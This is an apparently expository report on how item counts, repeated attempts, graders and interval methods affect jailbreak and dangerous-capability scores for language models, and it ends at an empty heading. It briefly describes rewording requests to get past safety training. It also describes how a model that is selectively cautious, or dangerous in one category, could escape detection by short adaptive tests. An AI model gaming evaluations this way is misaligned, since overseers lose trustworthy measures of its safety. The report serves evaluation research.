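# How the number and detail of test prompts affect AI safety scores

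## What a safety score estimates

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test language models to find out how often a model does harmful things and whether it can do them at all. They usually report the results as percentages. A jailbreak rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with, typically after a tester reworded or disguised them to get past the model's safety training. A dangerous-capability score is the share of tasks in a hazardous field, such as breaking into computer systems, that a model completed. Companies publish both kinds of score alongside new models, and researchers use them to rank models and attacks. Each score comes from a limited set of prompts sent a limited number of times, and a different set or a different way of grading would have produced a different percentage, though readers tend to take the scores as fixed properties of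 the model.

### From prompt to percentage

A jailbreak test begins with a list of harmful requests, called items, and n is the number of items. The lists are short. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at 100 to 500 requests and cites evaluations that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159.

The tester sends an item to the model, either as written or after an attack method has transformed it, and the model answers. Each answer is one attempt, and k is the number of attempts per item. A grader then classifies each answer as a safety failure (1) or not (0). The grader can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model given written instructions. The tester combines the verdicts on each item, then averages across items to get the attack success rate (ASR).

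The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it suggests a share of attacks, but researchers normally compute the share of attack goals on which the attack worked, by whatever rule they chose. An ASR with no further description therefore doesn't specify what it is a share of.

The choice of grader can greatly change a safety score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran 50 harmful requests against three models, or 150 pairs of request and model. For one attack method, a rule that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 as failures (96.0%), while a language model following published grading instructions counted 4 (2.7%). As the paper notes, this disagreement does not by itself show which grader was wrong, since the two may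 define a failure differently.

Testers produce dangerous-capability scores in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source program for running such tests. UK AISI's *Tutorial* describes an evaluation as a dataset of samples, a "solver" that produces an answer to each, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. The items may be multiple-choice questions, open questions that another model grades, or "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model works inside an isolated computer to find a hidden string of text. In these challenges, one attempt is a whole run of many turns, including commands and their output, and the grader only checks whether the model's submission contains the string. (Inspect's sample challenge allows up to three submissions within one run, which still counts as one attempt here.) For example, the post *assuring agent safety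 evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the newest models tested solved 55% of a private set of capture-the-flag tasks at least once in 10 attempts.

In a jailbreak test, a 1 marks an answer the model should have refused to give, while in a capability test it marks a completed task. Refusals lower both scores. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, an empty answer or a detected refusal counts as 0 by default and stays in the denominator, so a model that declines to try hacking tasks can get the same low score as one that tries and fails. The formulas below also apply to capability tests if the probability of solving the task replaces the probability of failure.

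### The target quantity

People use these 200 requests mainly to learn how the model behaves on similar requests. Statisticians call the number computed from the data an estimate and the number it is meant to approximate an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to ASRs, and this report calls the estimand the "target quantity". To define it, a tester has to specify the population of items, how many attempts the model gets and how their results are combined, which wordings count, and who or what decides that an answer is a failure.

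The population of items is the hardest part of the estimate to justify. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption lets testers apply ordinary sampling theory, but people wrote the requests in a jailbreak test, filtered them and removed near-duplicates rather than drawing them at random. Beyer and colleagues add that real-world requests won't necessarily resemble the ones in the test. It is probably safest to define the population as requests of the kind that the test's writers would write, which may not be the kind that people worry about.

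A tester can also treat the score as describing only the prompts on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty differs because the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider universe, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

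The choice of target quantity also determines whether the grader can be wrong. If the target is "the share of answers that this grader flags", the grader is right by definition, but that share is rarely what anyone wants to know. Chouldechova and colleagues define the target by a set of success criteria, applied without error. They treat the working grader as an imperfect stand-in, so its mistakes become errors in the score.

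A safety score can change because of sampling noise or because it measures a different quantity. If a tester wants to know how often a model fails on a single attempt, trying 40 items once each gives a noisy estimate of that rate, and more items will improve it. If the tester instead uses 5,000 items but counts an item as a failure when any of 20 attempts on it fails, the result is a precise estimate of how often at least one attempt in 20 fails. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison any fairer.

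### Bias, variance and error bars

Bias is the part of the error that does not average out. NCME, the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines it in the statistical sense as "systematic error in a test score", meaning the gap that would remain between the average score and the target quantity if the test were repeated endlessly. Graders can be a source of bias. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each truly comply with half of all harmful requests, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. But the grader raises more false alarms on one model's answers and misses more real failures in the other's, so the expected scores are 60% and 46%, a gap that adding items would not close.

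A score's variance is its average squared distance from its mean over repeats of the test. Miller splits this variance into the sum of two parts. One part comes from the random choice of items, and the other from the model giving different answers to the same item.

The standard error is the square root of that variance. It measures how far the estimate typically falls from the target quantity because of sampling. For n independent items, each with a single verdict of 0 or 1, and an average score of s, Miller gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n).

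A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repeats of the test, would capture the target quantity 95% of the time if there is no bias. The usual formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 requests produce a failure, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The usual formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0 or 1, and developers hope for jailbreak rates near 0. When each verdict is 0 or 1, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval instead, which always stays between 0% and 100%.

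### Items, attempts and reruns

"We ran the model 2,000 times" could describe three test designs that are not interchangeable: 2,000 items with one attempt each, 200 items with ten attempts each, or ten runs of a whole 200-item test.

Adding items reduces both parts of Miller's variance, while adding attempts per item reduces only the part that comes from the model's inconsistency. Repeated answers to one request give no information about requests that were not on the list. Miller therefore warns against treating every answer as an independent draw. With 200 items and ten attempts at each, the standard error should be calculated from the 200 item averages. A tester who uses 2,000 as the sample size in the formula above will generally report too small an error.

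Rerunning the whole test shows how much a score varies by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, notes that when the same model is tested twice with ordinary random sampling of its answers, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. But if the items are the same and only chance differs between runs, ten reruns with one attempt per item are statistically equivalent to one run with ten attempts per item. Separate reruns add information when something else also changes, for example if the grader gives different verdicts on a second reading or the company has updated the model behind its interface. LatticeFlow, a vendor of testing software, documents repeats of the whole evaluation and repeats of individual samples as separate features, but neither adds new items. Ten reruns on one list of items may agree to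 within a percentage point, yet a different list could still give a different score.

### Two rates

Write $p_i$ for the probability that a single attempt on item i fails. Nobody observes $p_i$ directly; a tester sees only a handful of 1s and 0s for each item. The per-attempt rate is the average of these probabilities over items:

$$\text{per-attempt rate} = \text{mean of } p_i$$

If attempts on an item are independent, the chance that all k of them are safe is $(1 - p_i)^k$, and the chance that at least one fails is whatever is left over. Averaging that over items gives the any-of-k rate:

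$$\text{any-of-}k\text{ rate} = \text{mean of } 1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

The any-of-k rate equals the per-attempt rate when k = 1 and can only stay level or rise as k grows. It suits threats where the attacker can keep asking and needs only one harmful answer. The per-attempt rate estimates how often an answer to such a request will be harmful.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak results, makes the standard assumption that each request $i$ has a hidden success probability $p_i$ and that repeated attempts succeed independently with that probability. This is reasonable when the same text is sent repeatedly, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, where each new attempt builds on the last. *The Great Pretender* also uses a stricter count, in which an attack must succeed on all $k$ attempts. The expected score is then the mean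 of $p_i^k$, which falls as $k$ grows.

The literature has no standard names for these two rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls them ASR@1 and ASR@N, while Chouldechova and colleagues call them "one-shot" and "Top-1 of K". Chouldechova and colleagues also criticize papers for using "Top-1" inconsistently, often defining ASR ambiguously, and often omitting the computation from their released code. Capability testers use pass@k to mean at least one success in k attempts.

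Software settings can also hide the difference. *Scoring and metrics*, part of the documentation for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, lists three options for an item with several attempts: keep only the first verdict (the default), average them all, or estimate the chance of at least one pass in k attempts (pass@k). Switching from the first verdict to the average reduces noise without changing the quantity being estimated. Switching to pass@k changes that quantity, but the figure in the results table may look like the same kind of score.

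### Prompt granularity

The number of prompts also depends on how finely a tester divides the behaviour under test. This report calls this "prompt granularity", though the term has no settled technical meaning, and uses it to cover the number of wordings per item, the detail in the request, and the number of steps in a task. *PromptExp* (2024), which is about explaining a model's output, uses "granularity" for the parts of a single prompt (tokens, words, sentences or larger components). *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the word to behaviours, at three levels.

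A wording is one way of phrasing an item without changing its meaning, and m is the number of wordings per item. Asking each question in five wordings makes m = 5 but does not change the number of items, n. If the target quantity covers all reasonable wordings, then $p_i$ is an average over them, and a test with m = 1 samples only one wording of each item.

Adding detail to a request, by contrast, changes what the tester is asking for. A question about getting into a computer network can be general, or it can name the software, the version and the goal. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) calls a prompt's level of detail "prompt specificity". A set of vague requests and a set of detailed ones are samples from different populations of requests, even if each vague request has a detailed counterpart.

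Grading by steps is mainly used in capability tests. A tester can grade a capture-the-flag challenge once, on whether the model found the flag, or divide it into stages and grade each one. Even if the model did exactly the same things in both cases, the score would differ because the tester would be counting finished challenges in the first and stages in the second.

### A 200-item example

The examples from here on use a made-up model. Its tester draws n = 200 items at random from a large population of harmful requests. On 90% of the requests in that population, the model never fails, so $p_i$ = 0. On the other 10%, it fails on 30% of attempts, so $p_i$ = 0.3. The per-attempt rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

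Real models are less tidy than this, but their $p_i$ also varies widely between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated $p_i$ for each of 100 harmful requests by sampling a Llama 2 chat model 49 times per request. The average was around 20% in most settings, and many requests were effectively at zero.

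## Adding test items

The made-up model's true per-attempt rate is 3%, so we can calculate how far a test's estimate will typically be from that rate and how much adding items would reduce the error.

### The standard error of a rate

Start with a single item. The average of its k verdicts equals $p_i$ plus noise. One verdict of 0 or 1 has a variance of $p_i(1 - p_i)$, and averaging k independent attempts divides that by k. Of the two parts of Miller's variance, call the one between items $V_b$ (the variance of $p_i$) and the one within items $V_w$ (the average of $p_i(1 - p_i)$). The average for a randomly drawn item then has variance $V_b + V_w/k$. Averaging over n independent items divides this by n, and the square root is the standard error (SE):

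$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_b}{n} + \frac{V_w}{nk}}$$

For the made-up model, $V_b$ = 0.1 × 0.3² − 0.03² = 0.0081, and $V_w$ = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021. With one attempt at each of 200 items, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Ten attempts at each item reduce it to 0.7 points, while spending the same 2,000 queries on 2,000 different items reduces it to 0.4. More attempts at the original 200 items cannot reduce it below 0.64 points, because the first term alone contributes that much. About 570 items with one attempt each would match the standard error of the ten-attempt design with less than a third of the queries.

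Adding good test items takes more work than running more queries, because someone has to write each request, check that most developers would consider it harmful, and make sure it isn't a near-copy of another. The returns also diminish, because halving the standard error takes four times as many items. This is probably why most jailbreak datasets have only a few hundred requests, which is often too few to support the claims researchers make. Beyer and colleagues report that key results from a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would be inconclusive at the usual 5% significance level if they were based on public datasets alone.

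Testing on part of a dataset makes this worse. Beyer and colleagues point out that it saves researchers computing time but makes more work for others, who have to rerun older methods on the same subset to compare them fairly. Researchers also often don't document which requests they kept. Beyer and colleagues ask for results on full datasets, or at least on small subsets that the dataset's creators fix in advance. Much larger collections exist. AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. One attempt at each of 24,000 independent items would measure the made-up model's rate to within about 0.1 points.

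### Why related prompts carry less information

That calculation assumes the items are independent, but harmful requests tend to come in groups of similar ones, such as ten questions about the same kind of fraud, or one sentence pattern with ten different nouns. A model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others, so the tenth verdict adds less information than the first.

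Suppose that every family has c items, and that ρ is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same family. The variance of the overall average is the sum of all the variances and covariances among the items, divided by n². Each item contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of its c − 1 relatives. Compared with independent items, the variance therefore grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

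$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (c - 1)\rho$$

With 200 prompts in families of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. If the made-up model's items were correlated this way, the standard error of the ten-attempt test would rise from 0.7 to 1.4 points. The tester needs new families, because writing more prompts for the same 20 would barely help. Even 2,000 prompts in 20 families of 100 are equivalent to only about 65 independent ones, and the limit for 20 families of any size is 20/0.3, or about 67.

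Miller brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, into language-model testing from the social sciences. The method doesn't require families of equal size or a known ρ. To get the square of the clustered standard error, the analyst multiplies the two deviations from the overall average for each pair of items in the same family, sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

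The correction works only if there are enough families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small mathematics model answer problems from GSM-Symbolic, where each template generates many variants of one school problem. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the value it was meant to estimate 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

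Resampling whole templates, a close relative of Miller's method, raised coverage from 51% to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. Qiu got better coverage by estimating ρ beforehand from separate data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage then reached 93% to 98% for the average score on one attempt, but for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts it stayed at 76% with ten templates. The value of ρ ranged from 0.74 for the mathematics templates to about 0.04 for programming tasks taken from the same software project, so a value borrowed from another benchmark may be far off. Neither of Qiu's benchmarks was a safety test.

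Security tests often have no family labels. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. They then measured how strongly the prompts clustered, on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and values near 1 mean strong clustering. The main part of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scored 0.63. The four sets they examined from Garak, an open-source tool for probing models' weaknesses, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

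Llewellyn and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that groups nearby prompts, gives each group a single failure probability, and averages over groups. The model infers the number of groups from the data. They tested it on the four Garak sets with two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, running each combination 25 times. Compared with methods that ignore the grouping, the statistical model cut the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. They also estimated that treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

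On one Garak set, the plain average put the share of attempts that failed at 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The corrected rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled groups, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Sampling noise can't explain these shifts, because all three versions use the same answers. The plain average weights every prompt equally, while the corrected one weights every group equally, so a group of forty near-copies counts as much as a single unusual prompt. The corrected average may well be the better quantity to estimate, but it measures something different. Mamba's interval was also narrower after the correction (24% to 28%, against 22% to 40% before), even though there were fewer independent prompts than the plain method assumed. The statistical model averages over the groups it found and doesn't allow for groups that another test writer might have included,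 so its interval describes this set of prompts and not the wider population.

### Intervals for small tests and low rates

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The average of a few dozen verdicts doesn't follow that curve if nearly all of them are 0, because the average can't go below zero and its distribution is therefore lopsided. Testers also calculate the standard error from the observed score, so a tester who happens to see too few failures will also underestimate the standard error.

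In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results from known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, had much the same problem.

They compared three alternatives:

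- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error that belongs to each candidate rate instead of the one calculated from the data.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution with no approximation. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, and it is usually wider than necessary as a result.
- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the data. After S failures on n items, the result is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

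The table applies all four methods to a test of 50 items with one failure, and to a test of 200 items with six.

| 95% interval | 1 failure in 50 (2%) | 6 failures in 200 (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Exact | 0.1% to 10.6% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% |

The alternative intervals nearly agree. The normal interval includes impossible negative rates in the smaller test, and its upper limit is a little over half of the alternatives' upper limits. The upper limit is the one that matters for a safety test because it indicates how bad the true rate could be.

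For the made-up model, whose true failure rate is 3%, the normal interval from 200 items with one attempt each contains the true rate in about 93% of tests. The whole interval lies below 3% in about 6% of tests and above it in less than 1%, so when the interval is wrong, it nearly always makes the model look safer than it is. With 50 items, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 78% of tests, mostly because 22% of tests find no failures and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in about 94% of tests at either size.

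The choice between normal and exact intervals matters little for failure rates near 50%. In the earlier example of 75 failures in 150 requests, the two differ by only about 0.3 percentage points at either end.

Miller recommends the normal formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of items. They give no cutoff below which it fails because that depends on the case. Since the alternatives take only a line or two of code, there is little reason to use the normal interval on a jailbreak set of 100 to 500 requests. Wilson and exact intervals still assume that items are independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with related questions, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, and these simulations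 drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution as the prior. In further runs where the two distributions differed, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal interval.

### Comparing on the same items

Often the tester mainly wants a difference, between two models or between one model with and without an attack. If the two scores come from separate sets of items, their errors add up: the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, which is larger than either error alone. If both come from the same items, part of the error cancels, because a list that happens to contain many difficult requests raises both scores. Miller gives the paired formula, where r is the correlation between the two sets of item scores:

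$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses this design. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and sent them as written to eight models whose weights are publicly available. They then transformed the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

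To illustrate the effect of pairing, suppose those two percentages came from one model that gave one response to each of the 264 requests in each condition. If the two conditions used different requests, the standard error of the gap would be 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 13.6 points. If they used the same requests and the correlation were 0.5 (an assumed value), the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the interval would run from about 3.3 to 11.9 points. An unpaired test would need about 516 requests per condition to be as precise.

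Pairing doesn't remove other errors. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by hazard category, partly because they couldn't calculate proper margins of error for them. Their automated grader made more mistakes than their target allowed, and a margin based on sampling alone would not have included those mistakes. Each category's result also rests on only 24 requests, which the benchmark transformed repeatedly to generate its attack prompts.

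A paired test can also be too small to detect the difference its users care about. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes 969 questions. He sets the variance of the item-by-item differences at 1/9, but the assumptions he states imply 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. Most jailbreak datasets contain fewer questions than either number.

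A paired analysis needs the verdict on every item, so readers can't do one from published averages alone. *evalci* compares nine models using their published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and therefore has to treat the scores as unpaired. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. A paired analysis of the item-level verdicts might have separated some of those pairs without adding questions.

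### Choosing items instead of adding them

So far every item has counted the same, but some items tell models apart much better than others. If every model refuses a request, sending it to one more model will probably produce another refusal. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, turns this into a method for choosing questions. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m responds safely to item j is

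$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's "ability", meaning its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a safe response has a 50% chance, and its discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises around that point. An item's information is $a_j^2 P(1 - P)$, which is greatest when $P$, the chance of a safe response, is 50%. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, gives the model the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate and repeats.

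In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, applied this to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They collected one response per item from each of up to 192 models. In each of 20 rounds, they fitted the item parameters on three quarters of the models and tried out short tests on the rest.

Choosing about ten items adaptively rather than at random reduced the error in estimating a model's full score by 18% to 34% on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full test. The advantage shrank to 4% to 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar savings on six safety benchmarks. Their adaptive tests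 used at least 80% fewer items and still ranked models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation above 0.90, on every benchmark where that threshold was attainable.

Ten items can do this because the method uses more than a hundred other models' answers to the whole benchmark. It predicts the new model's results on the remaining items by assuming that the new model fails in the same pattern as the others. The result is an estimate of the full benchmark score, which is itself an estimate from a sample of requests. HarmBench had 296 usable items in this study, so the full score of a model that truly fails on 20% of such requests would have a standard error of 2.3 points. A short test that reproduced that score perfectly would reproduce its error too, and in practice the short test adds error of its own. One of the study's fixed 25-item tests typically missed the full score on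 TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by about 5 points. An error of that size may be acceptable for ranking very different models, but it is too large to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 6% one.

The selection also favours items on which models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models got the same verdict, and Spagliardi and colleagues did nearly the same when they built their fixed short tests. Such items can't help to rank the models already tested, but a safety tester would very much want to know if a new model failed one that all the others had passed.

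An experiment in the UK study suggests that unusual behaviour can have little effect on an ability estimate. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only in some cases, such as the harm category where the model was weakest. Caution on every request typically raised the estimated ability by 1.69 units, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. A model that became more dangerous in a single category could presumably also go unnoticed. A separate statistic, which checks whether a model passes difficult items while failing easy ones, detected at least 80% of the selective cases, but the researchers computed it from the answers to 196 items, not ten.

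Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of a reduced test. It can show that fewer items reproduce the benchmark's results, but not that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment or that the same items will stay informative for future models. Short tests are therefore best suited to repeated checks during development, when a team wants to know whether a familiar score has changed. Testers still have to write new items to learn more about requests outside the benchmark.

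## Repeated attempts on the same prompt

Testers repeat a prompt either to measure the per-attempt rate more precisely or to find out what happens when somebody keeps asking. The same answers can serve both purposes, but the tester has to combine the verdicts differently for each, and the resulting percentages can differ greatly.

### Averaging, "any" and "all"

Suppose the tester runs each of the 200 items ten times on the made-up model. The average of the 2,000 verdicts estimates the per-attempt rate, which stays at 3% regardless of the number of attempts.

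If the tester instead counts an item as failed when any of its ten attempts fails, the target quantity is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or 9.7%. If an item counts as failed only when all ten attempts fail, the target quantity is 0.1 × 0.3¹⁰, which is less than one in a million.

Suppose a second model fails on 3% of attempts at every request. Its per-attempt rate is the same as the first model's, but its any-of-10 rate is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, and its any-of-100 rate is 95%. The first model's any-of-k rate never exceeds 10%, because 90% of requests never make it fail. The table adds a third model that falls between these two, with a failure rate close to zero on many requests and a high one on a few.

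| Spread of failures (per-attempt rate 3% in every row) | Both of 2 | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 30% on a tenth of items, 0% on the rest | 0.9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uneven: beta distribution with α = 0.3, β = 9.7 | 0.35% | 20% | 52% | 75% |
| Even: 3% on every item | 0.09% | 26% | 95% | 100% |

The growth of the any-of-k rate therefore depends on how $p_i$ is distributed across items, and the mean alone is a poor guide to it. The curve $1 - (1 - p)^k$ rises steeply and then flattens, so extra failure probability adds little on an item that already fails often. For a given average per-attempt rate, the any-of-k rate is therefore highest when every item has the same failure probability. The curve $p^k$ bends the other way, so the all-of-k rate is lowest in that case. A tester who puts only the average rate into $1 - (1 - p)^k$ gets an upper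 limit on the any-of-k rate, which for the made-up model at 100 attempts is more than nine times the actual rate.

Most of the growth in the any-of-k rate around k attempts comes from items with $p_i$ near 1/k, because items that fail much more often have already failed and those that fail much less often probably haven't yet. If a tenth of all requests had a failure probability of 0.2% instead of zero, the per-attempt rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, which no ordinary test could detect, but the any-of-1,000 rate would rise by nearly 9 points.

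A tester who has run K attempts per item can work out the any-of-k rate for every k up to K without further assumptions. For an item with s failures, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one failure:

$$1 - \binom{K-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}$$

If an item failed once in 100 attempts, a random 10 of those attempts have a 10% chance of including the failure, so the item counts as 0.1 of a failure in the any-of-10 rate. Publishing the whole curve of any-of-k rates requires no extra attempts, and readers then don't have to guess which k a headline figure refers to.

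### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much verdicts vary on harmful requests without a jailbreak. He sent 876 requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. The 20 attempts combined five random seeds with four temperatures from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word; at 0 it should always pick the most likely one.) A language model classified each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 attempts.

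Some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help. On average across the models, the verdict changed for 24.9% of requests when there were three categories. With two categories, it changed for 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

Larsen also calculated how well one attempt represents an item. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt matched the majority verdict of all 20 attempts 92.5% of the time. Agreement depended strongly on temperature:

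| Attempts used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Majority used for comparison | of 5 | of 5 | of 5 | of 5 | of 20 |

These figures slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because the attempts being tested also count toward the majority. This matters most at fixed temperatures, where each attempt is one of five votes.

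Larsen concludes that one attempt per item is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. That is right if the tester needs a verdict on a particular request, but one attempt per item already gives an unbiased estimate of the overall per-attempt rate. Some items look worse than they are and others look better, and these errors average out, so a 7.5% disagreement about individual items doesn't mean the score is off by 7.5 points.

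The majority verdict is also an odd standard for safety, because it counts a model that complies with a request on 30% of attempts as refusing it. For the made-up model, taking the majority of five attempts would lower the score from 3% to 1.6%, and with more attempts the score would approach zero, although the model would be no less dangerous. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, but the average is better for measuring how often harm occurs.

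Even at temperature 0, the verdict changed across five seeds on between 5% and 12% of requests. Llama 3.1 gave word-for-word identical answers across all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%. The answers probably varied because of tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic. The grader also added variation, giving mixed verdicts on 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical.

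Verdicts varied much more on some topics than on others. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that, for Llama 3.1, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a request's 20 verdicts agreed. This is some evidence that real models are closer to the concentrated or uneven rows of the first table than to the even one, though 20 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 200 attempts.

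Repeating each prompt many more times gives better estimates for individual prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 attempts with 100 on about 90 requests from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark organised by risk category. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports about 225 requests for what looks like the same design. Broadwater reports that estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 attempts per request, and further attempts added little precision. More attempts can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of requests.

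Broadwater argues that testing with few attempts hides failures, partly on the grounds that the share of requests with no failures fell for every model when attempts rose from 3 to 100. That share is one minus the any-of-k rate, so for any imperfect model it can only fall as k grows. It would have fallen even if three attempts had measured the per-attempt failure rate exactly. Stronger evidence would be two models with equal average scores at three attempts and clearly different averages at 100. The models' three-attempt scores already differed substantially, ranging from about 0.77 to 0.99.

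In one of Broadwater's comparisons, the definition of failure mattered more than the number of attempts. Across 9,000 answers from each model at temperature 0, Gemma gave explicitly harmful answers 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). The ratio rose to 11.4 when other failures to refuse also counted, then fell to 2.5 when incoherent answers counted as well, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish on 6% of attempts.

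### Forecasting many attempts from a few

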